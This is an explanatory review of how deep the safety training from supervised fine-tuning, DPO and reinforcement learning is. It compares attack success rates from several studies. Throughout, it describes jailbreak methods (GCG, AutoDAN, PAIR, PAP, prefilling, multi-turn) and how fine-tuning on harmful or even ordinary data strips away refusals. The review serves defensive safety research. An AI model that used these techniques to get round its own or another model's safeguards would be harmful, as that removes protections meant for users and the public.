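# How Deep Is the Safety Produced by Supervised, Preference-Based and Reinforcement Learning Methods?

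## What does it mean for safety training to be deep, and what does each method train?

Developers first train a large language model on a huge collection of web pages, books and code to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organizations and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat assistant, answers in two sentences and stops. The training that turns a base model into an assistant is called post-training.

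Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to behave well in general. A base model has little tendency to refuse. Given a request for something dangerous, it writes what would plausibly come next, which is often the dangerous content. Developers can change this by giving the model good answers to imitate, showing it pairs of better and worse answers, or letting it write its own answers and rewarding the good ones. They can also combine any of these methods with a written statement of principles, or with training to think a request through before answering. Each method can produce a model that refuses nearly everything it should in an ordinary test, but it is less clear how much it takes to undo the result.

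### Three tests of depth

Safety is deep to the extent that trained safe behavior holds when something changes after training. Researchers test this in three ways. They fine-tune the model again, either on harmful examples (harmful fine-tuning) or on ordinary, harmless task data (benign fine-tuning), and check whether it still refuses harmful requests. They prefill its answer, writing the first words of the answer or the reasoning and letting the model continue. They also shift the distribution by using inputs unlike those in the safety training, such as requests in another language, long conversations, or strings of odd characters that an automated search has found to weaken refusals.

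The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. A lower ASR is safer. A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so a careful comparison also reports over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) and *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) both measure over-refusal with XSTest, a benchmark that includes many such requests.

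A model can pass one of these tests and fail another because each test changes something different. Prefilling changes only the text the model has to continue, distribution shift changes only the request, and fine-tuning changes the weights. A model trained on answers that start badly and then turn into a refusal learns to recover from a harmful opening, so prefilling attacks will mostly fail. But further training can overwrite this behavior, because it depends on a pattern in the weights.

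Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, built a model that shows the split. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already safety-trained, on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the model was trained to refuse immediately, and the other half to refuse after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Mixing in ordinary instructions preserved its general ability. They then measured ASR on harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a 330-request benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge.

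| Test | ASR, Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Distribution shift (suffix found by search) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Benign fine-tuning (summarization data) | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Harmful fine-tuning (100 examples) | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The retrained model's safety is deep under prefilling, but after fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, attacks still succeed more than half the time. In the benign row, some of the apparent shallowness comes from an abrupt start to fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps of the same summarization training, the original model's ASR fell from 23.4% to 3.8%. The same change did not help against harmful fine-tuning, where ASR was 89.4%.

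### The first few tokens

The usual account of shallow safety also comes from Qi and colleagues. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply to a harmful request with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, so they tested the effect of such openings on base models with no safety training. The base Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully without a set opening, and 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety training only needed to teach them to start one.

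To see whether it had supplied more than that, they compared safety-trained and base models token by token along harmful answers, using KL divergence to measure how much the models' output probabilities differed. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after them. Safety concentrated in so few tokens should be quick to remove, and it was. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the output probabilities changed most at the first tokens.

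Their explanation applies to both imitation and reinforcement learning. People who write example answers would never begin a harmful reply and then refuse, so a model trained to imitate them never sees an example of this. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once those all open with a refusal, there is rarely a harmful opening for the reward to penalize. The numbers are specific to Llama-2 and Gemma, models from 2023 and 2024, but the explanation is more general because it depends on what the training objectives do and do not affect.

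### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example answers token by token. For a request $x$ and an example answer $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the next token of the example after the request and the tokens before it. Training lowers this sum, which makes the example text more probable. Lambert points out that pretraining uses the same loss. The main difference is that the tokens of the request do not count, so the model learns to write answers and not questions.

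For safety, the examples are harmful requests paired with refusals. At each token, the loss pushes up the score of the correct token with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gives it. The push is 0.95 if the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.05, but only 0.02 if, twenty tokens in, it already gives the next token a probability of 0.98.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this observation into a theorem. They call a model's tendency to continue in the direction the text has already taken "autoregressive consistency". They assume that past some position the base model gives every next token of a training answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The gradient of the output probabilities at those later positions then stays below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a bound on how strongly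 the model's output scores depend on its weights. By their analysis, learning therefore concentrates on the early tokens in both SFT and preference optimization. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B don't fully meet the assumption. Their next-token probability climbs steeply after the first positions but settles nearer to 0.5 than to 1, so late tokens still provide some training signal. The bound also applies only to the start of training and doesn't cover what happens as the weights change.

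SFT has no term that lowers the probability of a bad answer. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred answers in a dataset of human preferences, and the probability of the rejected answers also rose. The preferred and rejected answers to a prompt share a topic and a conversational format, which probably explains much of this increase. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions have less in common, so the result may only partly apply to safety data.

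### Preference optimization: DPO and ORPO

Preference optimization puts the bad answer into the loss. It trains on pairs, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same request, without sampling new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the best-known version, DPO, whose loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

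The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The log-ratio $g(y)$ compares an answer's probability under the current model with its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's.

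The constant $\beta$ controls how far training widens the gap between each pair's two log-ratios. Each pair's gradient has a weight that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as this gap grows. At a gap of 20, the weight is about 0.12 with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 0.00005 with $\beta = 0.5$. A high $\beta$ therefore stops the learning sooner and keeps the model closer to the reference.

Zhao and colleagues see a problem here for refusals, because the learning signal fades once the margin between the refusal and the harmful answer is wide, even if the refusal is still improbable. A model can widen that margin just by making the harmful answer less likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace a related problem to the way such losses couple the gradients of the two answers, so that both probabilities can rise or fall together. In the pattern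 Lambert describes, both fall, and the probability of the rejected answer falls further. Some of the lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data, and nothing in the loss makes those answers safe.

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, drops the reference model and keeps the SFT loss on the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

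$P_\theta$ is an average probability per token, which keeps long answers comparable with short ones. The SFT term keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer however wide the margin gets, so its training signal does not fade as DPO's does. The odds-ratio term is a penalty with a small weight. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for Mistral 7B and 0.2 for Llama-2 7B. The formula has no reference model, so no term holds the weights near their starting point.

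### Online reinforcement learning: PPO and GRPO

Online reinforcement learning (online RL) trains on answers that the model itself samples and a reward scores. The reward $r(x,y)$ may come from a reward model (a network that has learned to predict human preferences), from a classifier of harmful content or from a fixed rule. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

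The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model being trained for diverging from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the model being trained can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

DPO comes out of this same objective. The best possible solution to it has the form

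$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

which is each answer's old probability times a factor that grows with its reward. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the request. In a comparison of two answers to one request that term cancels, and the expression inside the DPO loss is what remains. So DPO and online RL have the same ideal endpoint if the preferences behind them are the same. Any difference in depth between them has to come from the answers they train on and from the path that training takes. The formula has another consequence: an answer with no probability under the reference model gets none afterwards, however high its reward.

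Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic algorithm for this, approaches the solution in small steps. The model writes an answer, and a second network, the value function, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule switches off the gradient for a token once its probability has moved past a set limit in the direction its advantage favors, measured from when the model wrote the answer.

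Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value function. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same request, and the algorithm grades each against the rest. In the form that appears in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

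and with a single reward for the whole answer, every token in it gets the same value. The clipping rule and the KL penalty stay.

Suppose the model samples four answers to a harmful request, three safe ones with reward 1 and one unsafe one with reward 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each safe answer gets an advantage of 0.25/0.43, or about +0.58, and the unsafe one gets −0.75/0.43, or about −1.73. The update makes the safe answers somewhat more probable and pushes against the unsafe one three times as hard as it pushes for each safe one. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. With the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, the advantages would be +0.5 and −1.5.

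If all four answers are safe, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the update. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Only the KL penalty still changes the model, pulling it back toward the reference. A model that gives one unsafe answer in a hundred will produce one in only about 4% of these groups, so the reward provides less signal as the model improves. Some versions of the algorithm discard groups whose rewards are all the same. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses one such version on mathematics, keeping a group only if it contains at least one right and one wrong answer. The reward also has no effect when all four answers are harmful, which is a good reason to teach a base model some refusals by SFT before reinforcement learning starts.

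SFT would keep updating the model on that request. If the example refusal opens with an apology and the model prefers to open with a plain "I can't help with that", the loss keeps pushing the model toward the apology, even though both are safe, because it measures the distance to one particular text. DPO falls somewhere between the two. Its signal also fades, but this happens as the margin between the two responses in a fixed pair grows, regardless of what the model would now write.

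### Whose answers the model trains on

On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data are answers written by people or another model. PPO and GRPO use on-policy data by design, though in practice the model has often been updated a few times since it generated the answers. SFT data are usually off-policy, and the preference pairs for DPO are off-policy by default.

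The loss and the source of the data are separate choices. In rejection sampling, developers sample many answers from the current model, keep those that a reward model scores highest, and run ordinary SFT on them, so the model learns by imitation from on-policy data. The source of DPO pairs also varies. According to Lambert, the pairs for Tülu 3 included answers from the model being trained, while those for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took every preferred answer from one large outside model and every rejected answer from a small one. An experiment that compares SFT on human text with GRPO therefore changes both the loss and the data source, and either could explain a difference in depth.

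### Written principles and written reasoning

Constitutional training keeps these objectives but has a language model, rather than people, do the judging. The model follows a constitution, or model spec, which is a written document that sets out how a model should behave and often why. It can use the document to revise draft answers, which yields examples for SFT, or to pick the better of two answers, which yields pairs for DPO or for training a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early form in which a model labels the preference data on harmlessness and humans contribute only a text rubric. Character training uses the same methods to instill stable traits and values.

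Reasoning-based safety training changes the text to which the objectives apply. The model learns to reason in writing about whether and how to answer before it answers. Kim and colleagues started with a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and ran a light round of SFT on about 3,600 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it with GRPO, sampling eight answers per request. For harmful requests, the reward was 1 if a moderation classifier's highest harm score stayed under 0.1, and otherwise one minus that score. For harmless requests, a general preference model scored helpfulness. In early runs on harmful requests alone, the reward soon saturated, the reasoning dwindled and the model began refusing harmless requests too. Kim and colleagues therefore added harmless and ambiguous requests to the training mix. OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, also has the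 model reason about explicit guidelines.

### Why the methods might differ in depth

The objectives give grounds for several expectations, all of them hypotheses, and they do not point the same way.

DPO's loss covers every token of the harmful answer, while SFT on refusals never trains on those tokens. Preference methods might therefore affect the model's behavior further into an answer than SFT does, and so do better under prefilling. However, the theorem of Lyu and colleagues predicts weak late gradients for both losses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also suggests that the loss alone does not determine how deep the training goes. It compared standard DPO with DPO on data introduced in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO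 and 9.0 with the staged version, which was also more robust to prefilling.

Training a model on its own answers might disturb it less, because the updates reweight what it already writes and, in GRPO, vanish where its behavior is already right. Some researchers explain the better generalization of reinforcement learning this way. But the same property could make safety shallow. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning merely raises the probability of refusals the model could already produce, so the model keeps its ability to produce harm, and attacks outside the training distribution should still elicit it. The premise that reinforcement learning only raises the probability of existing behavior comes from studies of reasoning ability, and applying it to safety is an inference that needs its own test.

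Resistance to prefilling may depend more on whether the training data covers harmful openings than on the training objective. Neither human-written examples nor a well-behaved model's samples contain such openings, so neither SFT nor online RL trains the model to recover from them. Qi and colleagues trained recovery with an ordinary SFT loss, and Zhao and colleagues include the same kind of example in their method. If coverage matters more, a model trained with any of the objectives could pass this test given the right data, and the result would tell us little about the other two tests.

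Written reasoning might spread the effect of safety training over many more tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models with rewards that a program can check, reports that their KL divergence from the base model stays high along the whole sequence on safety data and low on general data. That is the opposite of the profile in Llama-2 and Gemma. However, a large divergence shows only that the probabilities changed a lot, and such a change could still be easy to reverse.

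Later training can also be on-policy, which may change what the fine-tuning test measures. SFT on harmful examples provides the harmful text directly, whereas on-policy RL reinforces only what the model itself produces, so a model that almost never behaves harmfully gives it almost nothing harmful to reinforce. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found signs of this protective effect. In one environment that rewarded harmful exploitation, two base models of about 7 billion parameters learned the behavior under GRPO, while safety-trained chat models of the same size showed little or none of it.

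The differences between methods may also be small. Lambert judges that the choice among DPO and similar methods matters far less than the starting model and the data, and rates DPO only slightly below online RL in general quality. If safety follows the same pattern, much of the apparent difference between objectives will come from differences between datasets.

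## With the same starting model, which method gives the most robust refusals?

Released models differ in size, pretraining and safety data as well as in training method, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that train the same starting model in several ways. In those experiments, online RL with written reasoning produces the refusals that hold up best under distribution shift. SFT models have resisted prefilling better than DPO models, although the SFT training data may explain part of the difference. Benign fine-tuning weakens refusals in both SFT and DPO models, but few experiments have run the same test on models trained with online RL. Most of the starting models had already had some safety training from their developers, so their results partly reflect that earlier training.

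### Imitation and reinforcement from one start

Kim and colleagues ran the most complete comparison. Their own method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), combines written reasoning with GRPO. After the light round of SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct further in four ways, with the same prompts and matched compute:

- SFT with reasoning, on eight reasoning traces and answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1
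- DPO with reasoning, on four pairs per prompt that TARS's reward had ranked, plus an SFT loss on the preferred answer
- RL without reasoning, with the same reward and settings as TARS
- TARS itself, which is RL with reasoning

The third model's start differs slightly, because Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning from its initial SFT round too.

Besides the harm and helpfulness scores, the reward for the reasoning models includes a format check, which gives 1 if the markers that open and close the reasoning appear in the right order and 0 if they don't. This number multiplies the rest of the reward. For example, if the moderation classifier gives an answer to a harmful request a top harm score of 0.3, the reward is 0.7 with the format intact and 0 with it broken. The classifier scores only the final answer, so the reward never directly penalizes harmful text in the reasoning.

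Each method ran five times, on sets of 2,000 prompts of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. Each run is scored on the share of attacks the model resists (100% minus ASR) and the share of harmless XSTest requests it answers. Plotting these two scores for all five runs gives the method's safety-refusal curve. One method is better than another only if its curve lies further out on both scores.

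Kim and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful behaviors, and combined them with four kinds of jailbreak (an input designed to get past a model's refusals). GCG and AutoDAN are white-box attacks, which need access to the model's weights or output probabilities. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes a compliant opening likely, and AutoDAN does something similar with readable text. PAIR and PAP are black-box attacks, which need at most the model's answers. In PAIR, another model repeatedly rewrites the request, while PAP wraps it in persuasive language. All four change only the request, so this is a test of distribution shift. Kim and colleagues did not prefill answers or fine-tune the models again.

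Averaged over the four attacks, TARS had the best curve, and RL without reasoning beat SFT with reasoning. As the share of harmful training prompts rose, both RL models became safer and refused more, while the SFT and DPO models changed little. Kim and colleagues conclude that SFT overfits to its training prompts, while exploration under a reward teaches the model to adapt to the request. TARS also did better than some much larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an 8B Llama with circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts the internal activations behind harmful answers.

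SFT may have done poorly partly because of its training settings. The SFT and DPO models trained at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, and both RL models at $1 \times 10^{-6}$. Those two rates are hard to compare because the objectives produce gradients of different sizes, but the SFT rate was also ten times that of the light initial round. When Kim and colleagues tried a heavier version of that round, with a rate of $1 \times 10^{-4}$ and twice as many passes over the data, the model gave less varied answers and had a worse curve after RL. The SFT baseline used three times that heavier round's rate. Kim and colleagues also tried two other SFT setups, one of which kept the best 8 of 16 sampled responses according to TARS's own reward, and neither fixed the problem. Both changed the training examples, though, so a lighter SFT run might still have generalized better.

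Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, found the same ordering in larger reasoning models, with a smaller gap. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B by SFT on three datasets of safe reasoning (STAR-1, SafeChain and R2D-R1). For online RL they used only the STAR-1 prompts, a reward model trained on general preferences, and REINFORCE++, which keeps PPO's clipping but has no value function. They also tested CPO (contrastive pivot optimization), a preference method, on R2D-R1. The table gives scores on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions that a reward model grades from 0 to 1, and refusal rates on AIR-Bench, which covers 314 categories of risk. Higher is safer on both.

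| Training | DeepSeek 7B, AttaQ | DeepSeek 7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

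RL beats SFT by 0.02 to 0.07 when both use the same prompts. Changing the SFT dataset moves the scores by 0.22 to 0.39, and training on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B less safe. Data therefore mattered far more than method here, which is consistent with Lambert's judgment about general quality. The AttaQ scores may slightly overstate RL's advantage, because a reward model grades the answers and RL trained the model to score well on another reward model. However, the gap is wider on AIR-Bench, which GPT-4o judged.

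The SFT results also depended on the starting model. SFT on STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39, but it raised the score of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture and pretraining, by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues attribute this to STAR-1's reasoning coming from DeepSeek-R1, which makes it similar to what a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 already writes. To check, they took the 60% of tokens in each STAR-1 example to which a model assigned the lowest probability and averaged their negative log-probabilities. The average was consistently lower for the DeepSeek model, which means the text was closer to what that model already generates.

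Granite also started with a higher score, which probably explains some of the difference, since Qwen3-8B started at 0.73 and gained only 0.05 from the same data. The starting score can't explain all of it, because the DeepSeek model overtook Granite after training. In the terms of the first section, STAR-1 is formally off-policy for both Granite and the DeepSeek model, but much closer to on-policy for the DeepSeek model. RL avoids this mismatch because each model trains on its own answers, and Jia and colleagues report that RL's advantage extended to Granite.

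They also measured how training changed the DeepSeek model's uncertainty at words such as "wait" and "but", where a line of reasoning can change course. Three versions of the model followed the same reasoning text, and the entropy of their next-token probabilities was measured at those words. On unsafe prompts, the average entropy was 0.24 for the starting model, 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL. On competition mathematics, it was 3.12, 2.73 and 3.00. SFT reduced uncertainty on both, while RL reduced it mostly on unsafe prompts, which may be why RL did less damage to reasoning ability in this model. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was 49.2% for the starting model, 47.5% after SFT and 49.7% after RL. On Qwen3-8B, however, the SFT model scored slightly higher than the RL model.

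These evaluations are a fairly mild test of depth. The benchmarks contain new questions, which is a form of distribution shift, but Jia and colleagues did not try targeted attacks, prefilling or later fine-tuning.

### When an attack controls the opening

In the TARS experiment, RL was safer than SFT on average, but not against every attack. RL without reasoning was safer than SFT with reasoning against PAIR but less safe against GCG. TARS was the safest against both.

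The reversal probably comes from where GCG places its forced opening. In a model without reasoning, the compliant opening is the start of the answer, and the model tends to continue it. In the two reasoning models, Kim and colleagues aimed the attack at the first words of the reasoning, because searching for a string that controls an answer a thousand tokens later would have taken too much compute. Even when this attack works, the model may end its reasoning and write a separate answer. They saw TARS write a harmful answer in place of its reasoning and then a safe one after it. In other cases, it refused right after the compliant opening, or rambled harmlessly and never finished.

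They then measured how often the format persisted and how safe the answers were when it did. These figures are for the models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Attack | Model | Format intact | Attacks resisted when intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | TARS | 68.7% | 92.8% |
| GCG | SFT with reasoning | 91.9% | 82.7% |
| PAIR | TARS | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| PAIR | SFT with reasoning | 94.8% | 73.0% |

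GCG broke TARS's format far more often than the SFT model's. But even when the format was broken, TARS resisted 83.8% of attacks, compared with 78.9% for SFT. Across broken and intact formats, weighted by how often each occurred, TARS resisted about 90% of GCG attacks and SFT about 82%. The gap is wider for PAIR, which leaves the opening alone and disguises the request.

The scoring favors models that reason. The evaluation counts the format as intact if the marker that closes the reasoning appears, and then judges only the text after it. A response with harmful instructions in the reasoning and a refusal at the end therefore counts as a successful defense, which is too generous if the user can read the reasoning. This doesn't affect the comparison of TARS with SFT much, since both models reason, but it may partly explain why RL without reasoning does worse under GCG. Kim and colleagues also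 point out that an attacker could try to elicit reasoning that leads to a harmful answer, instead of a harmful answer that replaces the reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues compared SFT with DPO using prefilling, which supplies the harmful opening that GCG has to induce through the request. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe and harmful answers mixed with ordinary instructions, then supplied between 3 and 25 tokens of a harmful answer. They also tested distribution shift with GCG, AutoDAN and multi-turn conversations that lead gradually to the harmful request. The figures are ASRs.

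| Test | Llama, start | Llama, SFT | Llama, DPO | Gemma, start | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 54.7% | 7.1% | 21.0% | 34.6% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| GCG | 30.7% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 19.0% | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| AutoDAN | 19.8% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 9.8% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Multi-turn | 52.1% | 51.1% | 52.1% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 44.6% |

SFT's advantage over DPO is almost entirely limited to prefilling attacks. The two methods are about equally robust to GCG, and on Gemma, DPO does better in long conversations. DPO also refused more harmless XSTest requests, 45.6% against SFT's 39.6% on Llama.

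Zhao and colleagues attribute the prefilling result to DPO's learning signal, which fades as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. Suppose the refusal has become 10 times as likely as it was and the harmful answer 1,000 times less likely. The gap is then $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, as in their experiments, the pair's gradient has a weight of only about 0.01, so learning has almost stopped. A refusal that started at a probability of 0.001 would have reached only 0.01 by then, whereas SFT would keep raising it because its gradient has no such weight.

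Their measurements fit this account. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the refusal's tokens a lower probability than the starting model did. DPO also changed the starting model's predictions mostly in the first few tokens, while SFT's changes were larger and spread more evenly. Their own method, DOOR, trains refusals with an SFT loss and lowers the probability of harmful answers with a separate term, so neither can disable the other. Its prefilling ASR on Llama was 5.5%, only slightly below SFT's 7.1%, so most of the improvement over DPO comes from the SFT part.

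But the SFT model had an advantage because its training data included the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues introduced, in which a harmful opening is followed by a refusal. It is unclear from the main results whether the DPO model was trained on them too, and in a separate test such examples made DPO considerably more robust to prefilling. The gradient argument gives a reason to expect some gap even with identical data, but it is also unclear how much of the 14-point difference on Llama it explains. Zhao and colleagues did not fine-tune the finished models again.

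### After the same later fine-tuning

Very few experiments train models with SFT, DPO and online RL from the same starting model and then apply the same later fine-tuning to each. The closest published comparisons cover SFT, DPO or both, but not online RL.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared DPO with steering, which changes a model's internal activations but not its weights. They used two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured ASR under two fixed jailbreaks before and after benign fine-tuning on Alpaca-Cleaned, a set of ordinary instructions. One jailbreak, AIM, is a role-play prompt, and the other, refusal suppression, tells the model not to use the usual refusal language. The study thus combines distribution shift with later fine-tuning. The results are averages over the three models, using the best of the three steering methods.

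| Method | AIM, before → after | Refusal suppression, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% |

DPO gave by far the strongest protection at first. It then lost the most protection, with ASR rising by an average of 27.1 percentage points across the two jailbreaks, but it was still the safest method afterwards.

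The size of that loss depends on how it is measured. The starting models, which had no added safety training, also became less safe, by an average of 21.5 points. DPO's lead over them shrank from 38.4 points to 29.9 under AIM and from 27.1 to 24.5 under refusal suppression, so DPO kept most of its advantage in absolute terms. The relative loss was much larger. The DPO models' ASR under AIM rose sixteenfold, while that of the starting models less than doubled. Over-refusal in the DPO models also fell to nearly the level of the starting models, which suggests that fine-tuning made them more willing to answer in general. Guan and colleagues trained no SFT or RL models, so these results don't show whether DPO is more fragile than either.

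Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of SFT in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training by SFT, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, and then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions. Before the Alpaca fine-tuning, all the models with extra safety training had an ASR of 0% on HEx-PHI.

| Extra safety training | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
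|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% → 75.4% | 7.3% → 63.6% |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0% → 85.7% | 0% → 72.4% |
| SFT, about 10,000 examples | 0% → 59.6% | 0% → 67.5% |

A perfect score before fine-tuning did not show that a model's safety was deep. The models with 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe than the models with none, and on Qwen even 10,000 examples did not help. Guo and colleagues did not test models trained with PPO, which they list as a limitation, and they say that other objectives might hold up differently. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) that the training method can at least change how a model computes refusals internally.

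After the 100-example fine-tuning, ten safety examples were enough to return ASR to 0% in both model families. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the fine-tuned model still represents a harmful request as harmful but no longer connects that representation to a refusal.

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and DPO, but from different starting models. Mistral 7B is the only model family they used for both methods. They trained the base version by SFT and the instruction-tuned version by DPO, then fine-tuned both on Alpaca. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, this fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from 23.9% to 86.5% for the SFT model trained on fixed refusals, and from 0.1% to 75.4% for the DPO model trained on a standard preference dataset. DPO's lead shrank from about 24 percentage points to about 11.

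Better training data nearly eliminated the remaining difference between SFT and DPO. For SFT, Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed refusals with answers that explained what was wrong with each request. For DPO, they sampled 50 answers per prompt from the model itself and built preference pairs from them, with preferred answers that were both safe and helpful. After the later fine-tuning, the harmful rate was 70.1% for SFT and 71.3% for DPO.

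The wording of refusals made a larger difference in Llama-3-8B, which they trained only by SFT. After benign fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers 79.8% of the time if it had been trained on fixed refusals and 60.6% if it had been trained on specific explanations. They argue that a fixed refusal is easy to learn and easy to overwrite because, like an arbitrary string, it hardly depends on the request. The gradient norm they measured at the model's output layer was 58.6 for a fixed refusal and 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence, but 7.3 for the explanations.

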